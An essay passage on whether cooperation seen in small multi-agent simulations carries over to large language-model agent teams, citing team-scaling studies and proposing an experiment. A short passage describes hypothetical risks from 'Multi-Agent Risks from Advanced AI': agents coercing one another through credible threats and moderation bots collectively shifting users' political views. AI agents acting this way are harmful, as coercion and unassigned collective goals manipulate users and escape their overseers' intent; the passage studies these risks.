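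Melting Pot also tests only part of the step to large systems, because it changes the partners but keeps the world and the trained agents the same. Its organisers moved on to language models, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest that tested language-model agents with varied partners in situations described in text. Small agents also still struggle with unfamiliar partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) proposes a method for working with such a partner when it may be out of sight, and tests it in cooking games and a two-player version of a Melting Pot mining game.

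### More capable agents and larger groups

As agents improve, they may need one another less. Suppose two agents attempt a task independently and can always recognise a correct answer. If each succeeds half the time, a second agent raises the chance of success from 50 to 75 per cent. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a second agent raises it only from 90 to 99 per cent, and time spent coordinating could easily cancel that gain.

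Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for this effect in 260 combinations of language model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six sets of tasks ranged from searching the web to repairing software. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, debated as equals, worked under a coordinator, or worked under a coordinator and could also talk to one another. Teams and single agents had the same total reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt.

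On average, teams did no better than single agents. But in financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, because members could study different documents in parallel. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the one before, a single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.6 per cent for the best kind of team and 17.0 per cent for the worst.

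Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results and found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45 per cent of tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide. On office tasks, agents that debated as equals raised the success rate from 62.9 to 66.4 per cent, even though a single agent was already well above the threshold. On command-line tasks, a single agent was below the threshold at 34.4 per cent, but adding a coordinator lowered the rate to 27.8 per cent. The effect behind the threshold was also not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested.

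These models had not trained as teams, so training may matter as much as ability. Avalon-M1, which had trained as a team, did better on average as an organisation than as a single agent, although Zarov and colleagues found no benefit on coding.

All the agents in Kim and colleagues' teams worked on the same assigned task, so the results are not evidence about goals that agents adopt themselves. But they are relevant to Softmax's plan to build ever larger agents out of aligned groups. In Softmax's theory, shared goals come from mutual dependence. That dependence may weaken as the members become more capable, though harder tasks could restore it. A test of the theory at larger scale would therefore have to make the tasks harder as the agents improve.

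Adding agents can also change the incentives. In the public-goods game with a doubled pool, an agent in a group of n gets back 2/n of every token it gives. With two agents, it gets back the whole token, but with a thousand it loses nearly all of it. The rule stays the same, but a selfish agent has more reason to keep its tokens as the group grows. Similarly, an orchard may survive harvesting by one greedy agent but not by twenty.

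Coordination also gets harder, as it did in Riedl's guessing game. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns a team takes rises faster than its size:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that once a team grows beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for its own reasoning.

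That conclusion does not hold for much larger budgets. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. For that many agents, the formula gives over 21 million turns, or about 2,100 per agent. That would be impossible with 4,800 tokens for the whole group, but a company with enough computing power might be able to run that many. The agents may also have communicated much less than the formula implies.

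The best group size can also depend on model size. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Finding this required varying both the model and the number of agents. Kim and colleagues leave open whether much larger groups would specialise or organise themselves spontaneously.

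### What large systems add

Most of the small agents in these simulations start with random weights and learn only from reward. A language model starts with habits learned from human writing, which may be why some Avalon agents were willing to die for their crew early in training. A language model can also recognise an experiment, such as the public-goods game, from textbook descriptions. A model that gives generously when it recognises the game might act differently when the same payoffs arise in an office task.

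Many language-model agents also have fixed weights while they work together. The argument that selfish learners climb a shared potential assumes that each agent keeps adjusting its policy to get more reward. Agents with fixed weights may adapt to what they read, but not necessarily in ways that increase their reward.

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, advanced agents might also form higher-level agents more easily than simpler systems, because they can copy themselves, share information, update their behaviour and perhaps read one another's code. In the example of the log that takes two to lift, each program could lift only if the other's code shows that it will lift too, so neither would risk lifting alone. The report notes that such transparency can make cooperation easier in theory but has no practical uses yet. It also warns that agents able to make binding promises can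 make credible threats. Large systems might therefore cooperate more than small ones, or coerce one another in ways that small ones cannot.

The programmer of a grid world sets every payoff, but nobody has a complete list of payoffs outside a simulation. A company may reward its agents for finished tasks, but customers' complaints and the threat of replacement by a cheaper model also affect which agents stay in use. These pressures may act over months, whereas a game of Melting Pot lasts about 1,000 steps. In the river simulation, changing one payoff was enough to leave the river clogged instead of clean, so a simulation that omits one of these pressures may predict the wrong outcome, however many times researchers repeat it.

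*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how a group of agents could come to act on a goal that nobody gave it. In its hypothetical example, moderation bots on a social network together shift users' political views, although each bot only filters out unwanted posts or tries to keep users engaged. The report calls its discussion of collective agency speculative and identifies no known case among advanced AI agents as of February 2025. The July 2026 incident is a possible but unclear case.

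### A study that could support extrapolation

Researchers could test whether being in an interdependent group leads agents to adopt a group goal, and whether the effect grows with scale. They could train language models with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters in groups of 4, 8 and 16. The agents would act in an environment like Cleanup, see how their actions affect others, and earn reward only for their own results.

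Each of the nine combinations needs many training runs, because the agents in one run influence one another and do not count as independent evidence. If a behaviour appears in all of k runs, the researchers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that it occurs in less than a share

0.05^(1/k)

of runs. With one run, this lower limit is 5 per cent. It rises to 74 per cent with ten runs and 90 per cent with thirty. Ten runs for each combination would make 90 in total.

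After training, the researchers would fix the weights and pair each agent with a stranger from another run, and no pair would meet again. They would then announce a new rule that lets the agent give up 1 point to spare the stranger a loss of 3. An agent that cares only about its own reward should refuse. To check whether agents give up the point out of habit, the researchers could include rounds in which doing so helps nobody.

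Some agents may help because of the text they were pretrained on. The researchers would therefore train copies of the same models alone for the same length of time, and subtract the share of these that help from the share that help after training together. They would also present the same choice as an ordinary office task, in case the agents recognise the experiment.

Suppose group training raises the share of agents that help by 6 percentage points for the smallest model, 12 for the middle one and 18 for the largest, whatever the group size. Each fourfold increase in model size adds 6 points, so the trend predicts 24 points for a model with 64 billion parameters. Before training that model in groups of 32, the researchers would publish this prediction with an error range of, say, 16 to 32 points. A result of 22 would support the trend, while a result of 3 would show that it did not hold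 at this size.

Even a correct prediction would cover only a fourfold increase in model size and a doubling of the group, in one kind of world. To say anything about 10,000 agents working in a company, the researchers would have to repeat the process with larger groups, longer tasks and payoffs closer to those the company's agents face, and publish a new prediction before each step.
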